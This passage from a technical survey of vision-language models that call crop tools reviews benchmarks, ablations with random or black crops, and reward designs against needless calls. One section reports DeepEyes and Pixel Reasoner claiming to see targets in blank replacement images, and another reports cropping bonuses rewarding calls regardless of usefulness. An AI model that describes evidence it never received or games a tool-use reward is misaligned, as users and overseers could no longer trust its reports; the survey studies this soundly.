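| | HR-Bench 4K | −0.14 | +0.14 | −4.51 |
| | HR-Bench 8K | −0.55 | −0.69 | −3.16 |

None of the changes from wrong crops or noise is statistically significant, but all the changes from planted mistakes are. Liu and colleagues conclude that both models largely ignore the returned image and answer from their own text.

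The comparison is somewhat biased against the images, because a planted mistake gives the model a specific wrong answer to copy, while a random part of a photograph usually suggests no answer. Keeping the reasoning fixed can also hide an effect, since text written after a genuine crop may already describe what the crop showed. This second problem probably matters little here, because both models usually crop only once. Corrupting the drawings in *See2Think* also lowered overall accuracy only slightly.

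### Six open models with and without their tools

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader set of tests on the released versions of DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Thyme, Mini-o3 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The benchmarks were V\*Bench, both HR-Bench sets, VisualProbe and a 1,919-question version of MME-RealWorld, and each model could make up to 12 tool calls per question.

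They began with the tool gap. For direct answering, they kept the model and its settings the same, turned the tool off, and replaced the tool prompt with an instruction to reason step by step. The first two columns show the percentage of correct answers, and the rest show tool gaps in percentage points.

| Model | V\*Bench, direct | V\*Bench, tool | Gap, V\*Bench | Gap, HR-Bench 4K | Gap, HR-Bench 8K | Gap, VisualProbe | Gap, MME-RealWorld |
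|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 0.0 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | +3.6 | −0.4 | +4.2 | +7.6 | +10.0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | +3.0 | +3.6 | +4.8 | +2.6 | +6.3 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | +5.5 | +4.8 | +5.8 | +21.3 | +11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | +6.9 | +5.0 | +3.8 | +11.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | +4.4 | 0.0 | −1.6 | +6.8 | −1.3 |

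DeepEyes did not score higher with its tool on any of the five tests. Mini-o3 scored higher with its tool on all five, with the largest gain on VisualProbe, a test created by Mini-o3's developers. Both Qwen3-VL models scored slightly lower with the tool on MME-RealWorld.

The V\*Bench gaps are small enough for chance to matter. Wang and colleagues ran Mini-o3 with its tool four times, and it averaged 85.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Using that average reduces the gap with the single direct run from 5.5 points to 2.8. Thyme made only about one tool call for every ten V\*Bench questions, so the change of prompt may explain as much of its three-point gap as the returned images do.

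### Random crops during the attempt

Whenever a model requested a crop, Wang and colleagues returned a random one of the same shape. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they did this while the model was working, so no later text could draw on a genuine crop. The model could also react to the wrong image, for instance by cropping again. The results below show accuracy on V\*Bench in percent.

| Model | Real crops | Random crops | Calls per question, real crops | Calls per question, random crops | Attempts that reached the call limit | Random crops, forced answer |
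|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | – |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% | – |
| Thyme | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% | – |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 | 84.8% | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 30.4 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 59.2% | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 | 38.2 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 50.3% | 69.6 |

One question asks what a glove is made of. When Mini-o3 received a random crop, it wrote that it had missed the glove and tried another box, but each later crop was random too. When DeepEyes received pure noise instead of its crop, it wrote that the glove did indeed look like rubber, as it had suggested before cropping. Mini-o3 lost 64 points and DeepEyes lost none, but only Mini-o3's text reflected what was in the returned image.

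The size of the loss is a poor measure of what a real crop contributes, because an attempt that used up its calls without answering counted as wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore added a control in which a model at the call limit had to answer at once, with the random crops still in the conversation (last column). The Qwen models recovered most of the loss, ending 17 to 18 points below their scores with real crops. Mini-o3 recovered much less and scored 36.6%, about the same as random guessing on V\*Bench.

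Even these smaller losses overstate the value of real crops, because a run of misleading images did more harm than having no crop would have. With forced answers, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.0%, 11 points below its score when answering directly, and Qwen3-VL-4B fell 12 points below its direct score. The tool gaps of 4 to 7 points are a better estimate of what the returned images added on this test.

The results also depend on the kind of replacement image. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% with plain black images, compared with 30.4% with random crops, and only 26% of its attempts with black images reached the limit. In the glove example, it treated the black image as a technical fault, went back to the original photograph and answered correctly. A random crop looks like a crop that missed its target, which gives the model a reason to try again.

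Mini-o3 can get stuck in the same way with real crops, though it rarely does. Wang and colleagues examined 1,528 ordinary attempts on V\*Bench. Twenty reached the call limit. All were wrong, and the model never used its last turn to answer. In failed attempts, it often moved a small window by about 3% at a time instead of looking elsewhere. In the attempts that ran out of calls, the share of crops that jumped to an unrelated place instead of narrowing the previous crop rose from 27.6% to 56.4%.

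### Measuring one call at a time

Replacing every crop mixes up the content of the pictures with the model's reaction to them. To isolate the content, Wang and colleagues measured single calls. They stopped the model at a given point, inserted the marker that opens an answer, and read off the probability of each option. From these they calculated the model's lead:

lead = probability of the correct option − probability of the strongest wrong option

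They did this before the call, after the call with the real crop, and after the same call with a random crop, averaging over three random crops. Everything before the picture was identical in the last two cases. The difference is the visual evidence gain:

visual evidence gain = lead after the real crop − lead after a random crop

Suppose a model gives the correct option 50% and the strongest wrong one 30% before it crops, a lead of 0.20. After the real crop the figures are 85% and 5%, a lead of 0.80, and after a random crop they are 60% and 25%, a lead of 0.35. The call raised the lead by 0.60, but 0.15 of that would have come with any picture, so the visual evidence gain is 0.45. The measured averages on V\*Bench were:

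| | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the lead after the real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Rise in the lead after a random crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Visual evidence gain | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Calls with a gain within 0.01 of zero | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Calls made when the lead was already above 0.95 | 37% | 21% | 64% |
| Average gain on all other calls | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

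DeepEyes's confidence in the right answer rose sharply after cropping, but 87% of that rise also appeared with a random crop. Perhaps a model trained to crop before it answers is less confident when it has to answer earlier. Qwen3-VL-8B made nearly two thirds of its calls when it already strongly favoured the right answer, which left no room for improvement. On the rest, the real crop had a large effect, 0.55 on a scale that ends at 1. Mini-o3's average is low because it makes many calls that each contribute little.

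A real crop can also be more harmful than a random one. In attempts that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, the average gain was −0.20, so the real crop moved the model towards a wrong option. Such models may find a lookalike object and then rely on it.

*When Should a VLM Look?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared each real crop with answering immediately and with random crops of the same size. The real crop did not clearly beat both alternatives in 47% to 84% of the calls made by released models, depending on the model, averaged over V\*Bench and the two HR-Bench sets.

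### Four groups of attempts

Wang and colleagues used the per-call results to sort whole attempts with fixed rules, applied in this order:

1. No call: the model never used the tool.
2. Calling without looking: its lead was above 0.95 before the first crop, or no crop brought a visual evidence gain of at least 0.01.
3. Looking without planning: at least one crop helped, but the model kept cropping after its lead had passed 0.95, or it reached the call limit.
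4. Calibrated: everything else.

The table gives the percentage of V\*Bench attempts in each group and the number of points the calibrated group contributes to the tool gap.

| Model | No call | Without looking | Without planning | Calibrated | Tool gap | Points from calibrated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 24.1 | +4.4 | +3.5 |
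| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2 | 70.7 | 3.1 | 20.9 | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 9.9 | 45.0 | +5.5 | +3.3 |

Wang and colleagues use the term "illusion of visual tool-use" for cases where a positive tool gap makes the model appear to use its tool well in general, although most of the gain comes from a minority of attempts. Raising or lowering the thresholds changed the shares somewhat but not the overall pattern.

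Part of this result follows from the definitions. The lead is calculated from the correct answer, so an attempt counts as calibrated only if some crop made the correct answer more likely. Attempts selected this way will account for most of the gain.

"Calling without looking" also covers two different situations. DeepEyes mostly falls in this group because its crops have no effect even when its answer is uncertain, while Qwen3-VL-8B mostly does because it already has the answer before the call. The 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's attempts in this group lower its accuracy by only 0.2 points, so those calls waste time but do little harm.

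The models' written reasoning gives some independent support for the grouping. The model had already stated its final answer before the first crop in about 58% of attempts classed as calling without looking, compared with about 28% of calibrated attempts.

### TextCall: training without returned images

As with SelfMark's marks, a model that loses its returned images only at test time may do worse because it was trained with them. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a method called TextCall, which replaces every returned image, in both training and testing, with a short note that the image output was skipped. The model still writes its reasoning and cropping code as usual.

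They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 worked examples from DeepEyesV2, the successor to DeepEyes. One copy received the real returned images and the other received the placeholder. They also tested the model without this training, having it answer directly. MMStar is a general test of image understanding, and the two CV-Bench sets cover spatial questions. The last column averages the six scores.

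| Version | V\*Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | MMStar | CV-Bench 2D | CV-Bench 3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answering | 80.6 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 62.8 | 75.5 | 84.8 | 73.9 |
| Trained with returned images | 78.5 | 69.3 | 64.4 | 61.3 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Trained with the placeholder | 78.0 | 73.1 | 67.5 | 62.7 | 72.3 | 73.7 | 71.2 |

The two trained versions differ by one question on V\*Bench, and the placeholder version scores higher on average. It is also faster, taking 2.91 seconds per V\*Bench question instead of 4.12 (29% less), or 2.22 seconds (46% less) if the program skips the cropping code. Encoding each returned image takes about half a second.

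Shao and colleagues propose that the useful part of a tool call is the text the model writes before the image is returned. To crop a handbag, the model has to write that the target is a handbag, that it is in the lower left, and why it matters. This text may direct later reasoning to the right first-pass tokens, and if those tokens already contain the detail, a second picture of it is redundant. The idea is reasonable and fits the evidence that models often fail to use information from the first pass. Training both copies identically except for the returned image is also a good test of whether the images mattered in this setting.

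But the direct-answering results are a serious problem for the hypothesis. Answering directly, the untrained model beat the version with returned images on all six tests and the placeholder version on all but HR-Bench 4K. If training with tool calls brought no gain over answering directly, there was no gain for the text to explain. Replacing the images with a placeholder did not hurt accuracy because the images had not helped. Shao and colleagues do show that training helped the model work in the tool format, since the untrained model scored only 62.8% on V\*Bench with the tool, but this gain only made up for accuracy lost by using the tool. They give no timing for direct answering, which should be faster than either version because it needs only one round.

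Their other experiments are also weaker support than they first appear:

- They gave Gemini 3 Flash 1,000 of the training questions with different information. It got 51.2% right from the question alone, 73.5% with the image, and 73.1% with the first reasoning step and the cropping code but no image. However, the image was the original photograph and not the returned crop. The reasoning came from a model that had seen the photograph, so it could give the answer away. Shao and colleagues checked the code for leaked answers but report no such check of the reasoning.
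- They trained versions on 9,500 examples with parts of the text removed. Averaged over V\*Bench, HR-Bench 4K and CV-Bench 2D, the full text gave 73.1%, reasoning without code 66.3%, and code without reasoning 61.8%. But removing both gave 71.6%, and on V\*Bench it scored 79.1%, above the 77.0% for the full text. Shao and colleagues explain that this version falls back on direct answering. That is probably right, and it means the text added nothing to direct answering on V\*Bench.
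- They shuffled the crop coordinates between training examples, so that the boxes no longer matched the images. With Qwen3-VL-8B and three training runs for each version, the averages were 78.3% for correct coordinates and 78.6% for shuffled ones. Text that told the model where to look should have become less useful when the locations were wrong. Shao and colleagues suggest that naming any region acts as a cue to reason about the scene.

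They then continued training both copies with reinforcement learning. The copy with returned images stopped calling its tool by update 300, much as Pixel Reasoner did without its bonus. The placeholder copy still called its tool on 75% of questions at update 800. It scored 81.7% on V\*Bench, answering two more questions correctly than the untrained model. But its score on CV-Bench 3D fell to 56.8%, which lowered its six-test average to 69.3%.

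Shao and colleagues limit their claim to current training data and tests, and they used one base model, one set of examples and a single run for the main comparison. Within those limits, their result shows that training on examples with crops can fail to teach a model to benefit from them. It doesn't show that a model that does benefit could do without the images.

### Why the results disagree

DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Thyme and Mini-o3 were all trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only Mini-o3 was strongly affected by random crops on V\*Bench, so the difference probably comes from their training. Mini-o3 learned from long searches in which a crop often misses the target and the model has to try again. DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner received a bonus for cropping, whether or not the crop showed anything useful.

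Liu and colleagues tested such a bonus by training the same model with different rewards and asking GPT-4o to answer each question from the model's crops alone. With a reward only for correct answers and the right format, the crops were enough for 28.8% of V\*Bench questions. With Pixel Reasoner's bonus, the share fell to 7.9%. Their own reward adds at most one point when another model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and adds more when the crops use fewer tokens than those from other attempts at the same question. This raised the share to 75.9%. Without the part that favours small crops, the model learned to "crop" the entire image, usually twice.

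Better crops made the model only slightly more dependent on them. Swapping in wrong crops lowered the retrained model's V\*Bench accuracy by 3.7 points, a small but statistically significant drop. The retrained model scored 91.1% overall, compared with 85.9% for Pixel Reasoner. On HR-Bench 4K the two models were less than a point apart, and DeepEyes scored higher than both.

Training also affects whether a model reports that a crop is useless. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* describes a test that replaces a model's first crop with a grey or black image. DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner still reported seeing the target in most cases. CodeV, which was trained with a judge that checked whether each crop was relevant, and FaithTWI, the paper's own model, rarely did.

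Replacing a crop also makes little difference to accuracy if the original did not show enough to answer the question. DeepEyes's crops on V\*Bench cover less than 1% of the image on average, which is often enough to show one object but not two. GPT-4o correctly answered 85.4% of the questions about a single object from these crops, but only 19.4% of those about the relative position of two. DeepEyes answered 86.8% of the position questions correctly, so it must have relied mainly on its first pass over the image.

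How much a model depends on its crops varies at least as much with the question as with the model. When Pixel Reasoner received random crops, it lost 2.1 points on V\*Bench, but on MME-RealWorld it fell from 64.4% to 49.3%, below the 54.4% it scored when answering directly.

In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test in which models should need the crop to answer. It has 300 open-ended questions about crowded streets, shelves, documents and maps, and in 99% of them the object asked about covers at most 1% of the image. They tested nine models released up to early 2026, replacing every returned crop with a black image of the same size. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the nine.

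| Model | VisualNeedle, direct | VisualNeedle, black crops | VisualNeedle, real crops | V\*Bench, black crops | V\*Bench, real crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3 | 12.0 | 56.0 | 84.3 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.1 | 13.3 | 48.0 | 87.4 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 31.2 | 75.9 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 85.3 | 92.7 |

On VisualNeedle, every model given black crops scored about the same as it did when answering directly, or lower, so the gains came from the content of the images, not from calling a tool. On V\*Bench, the models still answered 76 to 87% of questions correctly with black crops, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the benchmark depends little on returned images. Yet all nine models lost 5 to 21 points on it, far more than DeepEyes or Thyme lost with random crops.

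Some of that loss may occur because the black crops confuse the model. On HR-Bench, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 38.5% with black crops and 47.5% with only the text of the question. A useless returned image can evidently do more harm than having no image at all, as it did for the Qwen3-VL models in the audit.

These differences also explain why cropping looks better in experiments on failures. Ge and colleagues studied only wrong answers that a well-placed crop corrected and a random one did not, while the audits average over all questions, including the many that the model already settles in its first pass. Even among failures, the results depend on the model, as Ma and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL.

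A model can receive the right region and still answer incorrectly. On VisualNeedle, GPT-5.4 returned at least one crop containing the whole target in 77.0% of its attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 77.8%, but GPT-5.4 answered 31.2% of the questions correctly, compared with Gemini's 56.0%. Crops of any size counted, so in some cases the target may still have been too small to read. But after finding the target, GPT-5.4 made nearly ten more crops on average, while Gemini made fewer than two.

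## When a model should call a tool, and what needless calls cost

At every turn, a model with a crop tool can answer, look again, or stop searching and give its best guess. As in the break-even example, another look is worthwhile only if it is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one, and if the gain justifies the extra time. The correct answer isn't available to the model, so the decision has to depend on its confidence in its current answer. *ZoomLynx* (2026) trains a model to choose its calls, to recover after a useless crop, and to give up when another look is unlikely to help.

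### How often a crop adds nothing

A tool call is needless if the image it returns adds no relevant detail to what the model could already see. *R²* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study gave Qwen3-VL-8B a crop tool and had a Gemini model label more than 800 of its calls on each of two tests as necessary, possibly redundant, redundant or unclear. For each call, Gemini saw the question, the original image, all earlier text and crops, the current crop and the text that came straight after it, but not the correct answer or anything later. It was told to compare the crop with what a careful reader could have made out beforehand.

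Gemini labelled 28.8% of the calls on VisualProbe and 14.0% of those on ZoomBench as redundant. These figures are rough, since people who judged 93 of the ZoomBench calls agreed with Gemini on only 74%, even with "redundant" and "possibly redundant" merged. VisualProbe's higher share is also odd, given its tiny targets. Qwen3-VL cropped about 1.5 times per question on VisualProbe and 1.15 times on ZoomBench, so some of the redundant calls may be second looks at the same thing.

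Peng and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a crop must beat both an immediate answer and random crops. They find many more useless calls, 36% to 87% on V\*Bench for released models. For example, if a crop makes a number plate readable for the first time but the model does not use the plate, Gemini would label the call necessary, while Peng and colleagues would count it as useless.

Zhao and colleagues also sorted whole questions by having Qwen3-VL-8B answer each one five times with the tool and five times without. They classed a question as not needing the tool if the model was right at least four times with the tool and at least four times without it. They classed the tool as helpful if the model was right at least four times with it and at most twice without it, and used it in most attempts. The table gives percentages of questions.

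| Test | No tool needed | Tool helps | Hard either way | Tool hurts | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | 62.8 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 0.0 | 19.4 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 67.5 | 6.5 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 13.0 |
| ZoomBench | 27.1 | 12.4 | 35.8 | 2.8 | 21.8 |
| VisualProbe | 19.6 | 8.5 | 54.6 | 2.7 | 14.6 |

No V\*Bench questions counted as helped, even though the tool raised Qwen3-VL's score there from 74.9% to 84.3%. The rule is strict, and the gains apparently fell on questions that the model got right only some of the time. The labels also depend on the model. When the attempts with the tool came from Mini-o3, 12% of V\*Bench questions counted as helped.

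### Tokens and seconds

*AdaGround* (2026) compares one pass with two on OSWorld-G, where a model has to find an element on a screenshot. In one pass, Qwen3-VL-8B got 64.7% right, using 1,700 visual tokens and 0.9 seconds. Adding a second pass with a fixed 4× crop raised this to 70.7%, but took 5,300 tokens and 3.1 seconds in total.

Peng and colleagues, who developed the CounterCredit system, timed several cropping models on V\*Bench, one question at a time on the same kind of chip.

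| Model | Calls per question | Seconds per question | Useless calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.91 | 16.1 | 87.4% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 0.95 | 2.0 | 68.1% |
| Thyme | 0.14 | 2.3 | 36.1% |
| Mini-o3 | 2.50 | 7.3 | 40.7% |
| CounterCredit | 1.78 | 5.4 | 31.4% |

DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner make about the same number of calls, yet one takes eight times as long as the other, so the number of calls is a poor predictor of the delay. In the TextCall experiments, Shao and colleagues found that running the crop took only 15% of the total time.

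Tool calls can save time if they replace a very large first pass. *InSight-doc* estimates that shrinking document pages to 35% of their width and height and then zooming twice takes at most about a third as long as one full-resolution pass. The estimate comes from a simple model of how computing time grows with input length, not from a measurement.

### Rewards that make useless calls expensive

Plain GRPO gives useless crops full credit whenever the answer is right. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong et al., 2026) shows why combining accuracy and a preference for fewer calls in a single reward works badly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and every attempt, right or wrong, also earns a bonus of 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* calls. A wrong answer with no calls then earns 1, and a correct one after nine calls earns 1.1, so the model has little reason to search. If the bonus is a tenth of that size, correct attempts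 with no calls and one call earn 1.1 and 1.05. GRPO divides this difference by the spread of all the rewards, which mostly reflects right and wrong answers, so the bonus has little effect.

Their method calculates two separate advantages. The first compares all attempts at a question by correctness. The second, which has a smaller weight, compares only the correct attempts, by number of calls, so a wrong attempt never gains from making fewer calls. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B this way, with tools for running code and searching for text and images. They also removed training examples that the model could solve without tools in all eight tries. The table shows accuracy in percent for different weights on the second advantage. CharXiv is a test of reasoning about scientific charts.

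| Version | V\*Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | CharXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 46.3 |
| Weight 0 (plain GRPO) | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 |
| Weight 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 |
| Weight 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 |
| Weight 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 |

At the chosen weight of 0.15, tool use fell from 98% under plain GRPO to 2%, and accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points. The accuracy gain is less certain than the drop in tool use, because V\*Bench improved at only one of the three weights, though the two HR-Bench sets and CharXiv improved at all three. Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer distracting calls. Since the model now answers almost every question without a tool, the improvement must mostly be in direct answering.

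Zhao and colleagues tried to penalise only needless calls. They take the text that the model wrote right after a crop and calculate its probability with the real crop in place and with three random crops. If the text is just as probable with the random crops, the real one probably contributed little. This measure identified redundant calls better on VisualProbe than on ZoomBench. On VisualProbe, Gemini had labelled 62% of the lowest-scoring fifth of calls as redundant, against 28.8% of all calls. On ZoomBench, the figures were 19% and 14%.

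Each correct attempt then has a cost, which is the estimated number of low-scoring calls. If the question needs no tool, every call adds another 0.5. An attempt gains or loses according to this formula:

adjustment = 0.2 × (average cost of correct attempts − own cost) / 4

Suppose two attempts at an easy question are both correct, but one makes no calls and the other makes two low-scoring calls. The first has a penalty of 0 and the second a penalty of 3. The average is 1.5, so the first is adjusted by +0.075 and the second by −0.075. Whether an answer is correct matters far more than these adjustments.

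Averaged over seven tests, this training reached 68.1% accuracy with 0.99 calls per question, while plain GRPO reached 68.0% with 1.13. It therefore cut calls by 12% with almost no change in accuracy. The model also didn't learn when to skip the tool. On questions that need no tool, it still cropped 0.97 times on average, the same as before any training. Accuracy did rise from 47.6% to 61.5% on the questions where the tool hurts, but there are only 166 of these, so the gain is 23 answers.

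In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues applied the same training to Chain-of-Focus, a model that cropped on about half of all questions, and it stopped cropping completely. It then scored 62.6%, compared with 60.0% for the version its developers had trained to crop.

CounterCredit, the method of Peng and colleagues, both rewards good calls and penalizes bad ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 50% before a crop, 80% after it, and 75% after random crops instead. The crop added 30 points, but random crops would have added 25, so the call gets credit for 5. A correct attempt gets a bonus for calls with enough credit, and any other call lowers the reward by 0.05. Each attempt allows at most six calls, so the penalties can never make a correct attempt's reward lower than a wrong one's.

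All the versions below started from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B after fine-tuning on examples of cropping.

| Reward | V\*Bench | Average of seven tests | Calls per V\*Bench question | Useless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 80.1% | 68.9% | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| With charges but no bonus | 81.2% | 70.0% | 1.35 | 62.2% |
| With the bonus but no charges | 85.9% | 73.1% | 2.70 | 48.7% |
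| Both | 89.5% | 76.1% | 1.78 | 31.4% |

Unlike the other two methods, this one raised accuracy by making the calls better, without reducing their number. The share of useless calls is a biased measure here because the reward is built from the same two comparisons, as Peng and colleagues admit. But they also stopped each model at its first crop and made it answer. Compared with answering at once, seeing the real crop raised CounterCredit's score by 6.8 points and gave no gain to the version rewarded only for correct answers. That version is also a weak baseline. Mini-o3, which learned from similar examples, scored 87.4% in the same test, only four questions behind CounterCredit.

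*AdaTooler-V* (2025) scales the reward for tool use by how much the tool helps on each question. It measures that benefit with a single reference model, which the paper lists as a limitation because a tool that helps one model may not help another.

### Asking for the full image only when needed

To reduce computation, *VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) first gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B the image at a quarter of its pixels. The model then either answers or requests the full-size version. It doesn't choose where to crop, so its only decision is whether to make that request.

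When trained without a penalty, the model always requested the full image, because more pixels usually help. With a penalty of 0.1 for every request, it never did, because it could sometimes guess correctly from the small, blurred image. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise one choice or the other, depending on the question. They calculate the share of correct attempts at a question that used only the small image. If the share is below 20%, they treat those attempts as lucky guesses, and direct answers lose 0.1. Otherwise, requests lose 0.1. For example, if one direct answer and nine requests are correct, the share is 10% and the direct answer loses 0.1.

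On nine general tests, the model used about 51% of the visual tokens, and its average score was 101.4% of the original model's. Always using the small image gave only 92.1%. The worst drop was on ChartQA, where accuracy fell from 79.8% to 62.9%, and the trained model recovered all of that loss.

This method saves tokens but doesn't raise accuracy. The extra 1.4% comes from a large gain on one test of open-ended questions, and a version that Yang and colleagues trained on full-size images made nearly the same gain there. When the model requests the full-size image, it processes both images, which takes 125% of the tokens, so the method uses more tokens than starting with the full-size image once the model makes requests on more than three quarters of questions. On DocVQA, a test about documents, the method was more than twice as fast as a comparable model that always saw the full image, but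 on ChartQA it was slower.

### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores every step of an attempt, while an ordinary reward depends only on the final answer. In *What, Whether and How?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a process reward model could guide a cropping model as it works. They read 7,558 attempts by four cropping models, including DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, and found seven kinds of error. One is redundant reasoning, where the model settles the answer early but keeps reasoning.

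In their experiment, the cropping model writes eight versions of its next step. A second model, not specially trained for the task, scores them, and the model continues from the best one. This repeats for up to ten steps. Accuracy rose by 1 to 8% for three of the cropping models and hardly at all for Pixel Reasoner. Step scoring can therefore raise accuracy, but in this form it doesn't solve the problem of needless calls, because every answer takes far more compute. A ten-step attempt needs 80 candidate steps and a score for each.

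The models used as scorers were also inaccurate. Zhou and colleagues had five people mark the steps in 1,206 attempts as correct or incorrect, then asked a dozen models to do the same. People got more than 80% right. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored highest among the models, at 52.4%, but it missed nearly all the errors, and marking every step correct would have scored about 53%. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 71% of the cases of redundant reasoning, GPT-4o 33% and people 87%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be better judges.

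### Training the model to do without the crop

The most radical way to avoid needless calls is to remove the tool. Wei and colleagues do this with region-to-image distillation, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model on questions that stronger models wrote about small crops. The stronger models answer each question several times, and the method discards any without a clear majority answer. A smaller model then filters out the easy questions. The trained model has to answer from the full image, where "what colour is the bag?" could refer to several bags, so each training image has a box around the region the question is about.

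Drawing the box improves results, although the finished model is never given one. With 10,000 training questions, the average score over six tests was 70.9% with the box and 68.0% without it. Training on questions written from the whole image gave 66.9%, presumably because the strong models miss small details too.

Wei and colleagues trained three models, called ZwZ, on 74,000 questions. The table compares the scores of two of them, in percent, with those of tool-using models built on the same base. The last column averages the scores on these three tests and the English part of MME-RealWorld.

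| Model | Tool | V\*Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | no | 78.5 | 71.6 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| DeepEyes | yes | 85.6 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 74.4 |
| Mini-o3 | yes | 88.2 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| ZwZ-7B | no | 88.5 | 75.4 | 73.3 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | no | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | yes | 90.1 | 82.3 | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| ZwZ-8B | no | 91.1 | 84.4 | 82.0 | 81.9 |

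ZwZ-7B does about as well as the best tool-using model built on the same base model, and ZwZ-8B beats Qwen3-VL with a tool by 2.8 points. Both were about ten times faster than the tool-using systems on ZoomBench. But ZwZ-8B had 74,000 training questions that Qwen3-VL with a tool did not, so its lead doesn't show that it no longer benefits from cropping. On ZoomBench, ZwZ-8B scores 58.1% from the full image and 73.4% when it gets the right crop. Training cut that difference from 25 points to 15, but a well-placed zoom could still add a lot.

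### Which tasks still need a tool

Wei and colleagues divide tools by whether the model could predict the result. A web search brings in images or documents that the model could not work out from the picture, so it has to call the tool. They argue that cropping, rotating, denoising, detecting objects, estimating depth and drawing lines only rearrange what is already in the picture, and that a model can learn these skills in training. They make an exception when the first pass shrank the image, because a crop can then bring back lost detail. Their own training used images at full resolution.

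Wei and colleagues tested this idea only for zooming. For the other tools it is a conjecture, and it is doubtful for depth estimation, where a specialist network may supply information the model lacks. It is also doubtful for precise measurement, judging by how much Claude Fable 5.1 gained from its tools on charts. Wei and colleagues also left out questions about spatial relations and several objects, which they present as a gap to fill.

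Experiments by Ge and colleagues support the exception for shrunken images, and training cannot recover pixels the model never receives. Clutter may also limit how far training can replace cropping, since ordinary training without a tool could not do so on Helm and Gurevych's largest grid of muffins and chihuahuas.

In *Describe, Don't Ask*, Shen, He and colleagues (2026) object to the training questions used by a family of methods that followed ZwZ. In these methods, one copy of the model answers from the full image while another copy, which sees the crop, corrects it word by word. A question such as "what colour is the bicycle?" assumes there is a bicycle, so a model trained on thousands of such questions tends to name a colour even when there is no bicycle. ZwZ's questions name their targets in the same way, so the objection probably applies to it as well. Shen and colleagues replaced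 the questions with general requests to describe a region's parts, colours, text or layout, which need no written answers. Their evidence that this makes the model less prone to the error is a set of example cases, not a measured error rate.

The accuracy results are more solid, though mixed. Over eight tests, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 61.1% to 71.6%, against 69.5% for the best question-based method. On ZoomBench, however, it scored 61.1%, below all but one of the question-based versions. Its largest gain, from 36.4% to 66.0% without a tool, was on the test from *ZoomGain* (2026), whose questions models can answer once someone enlarges the right region.
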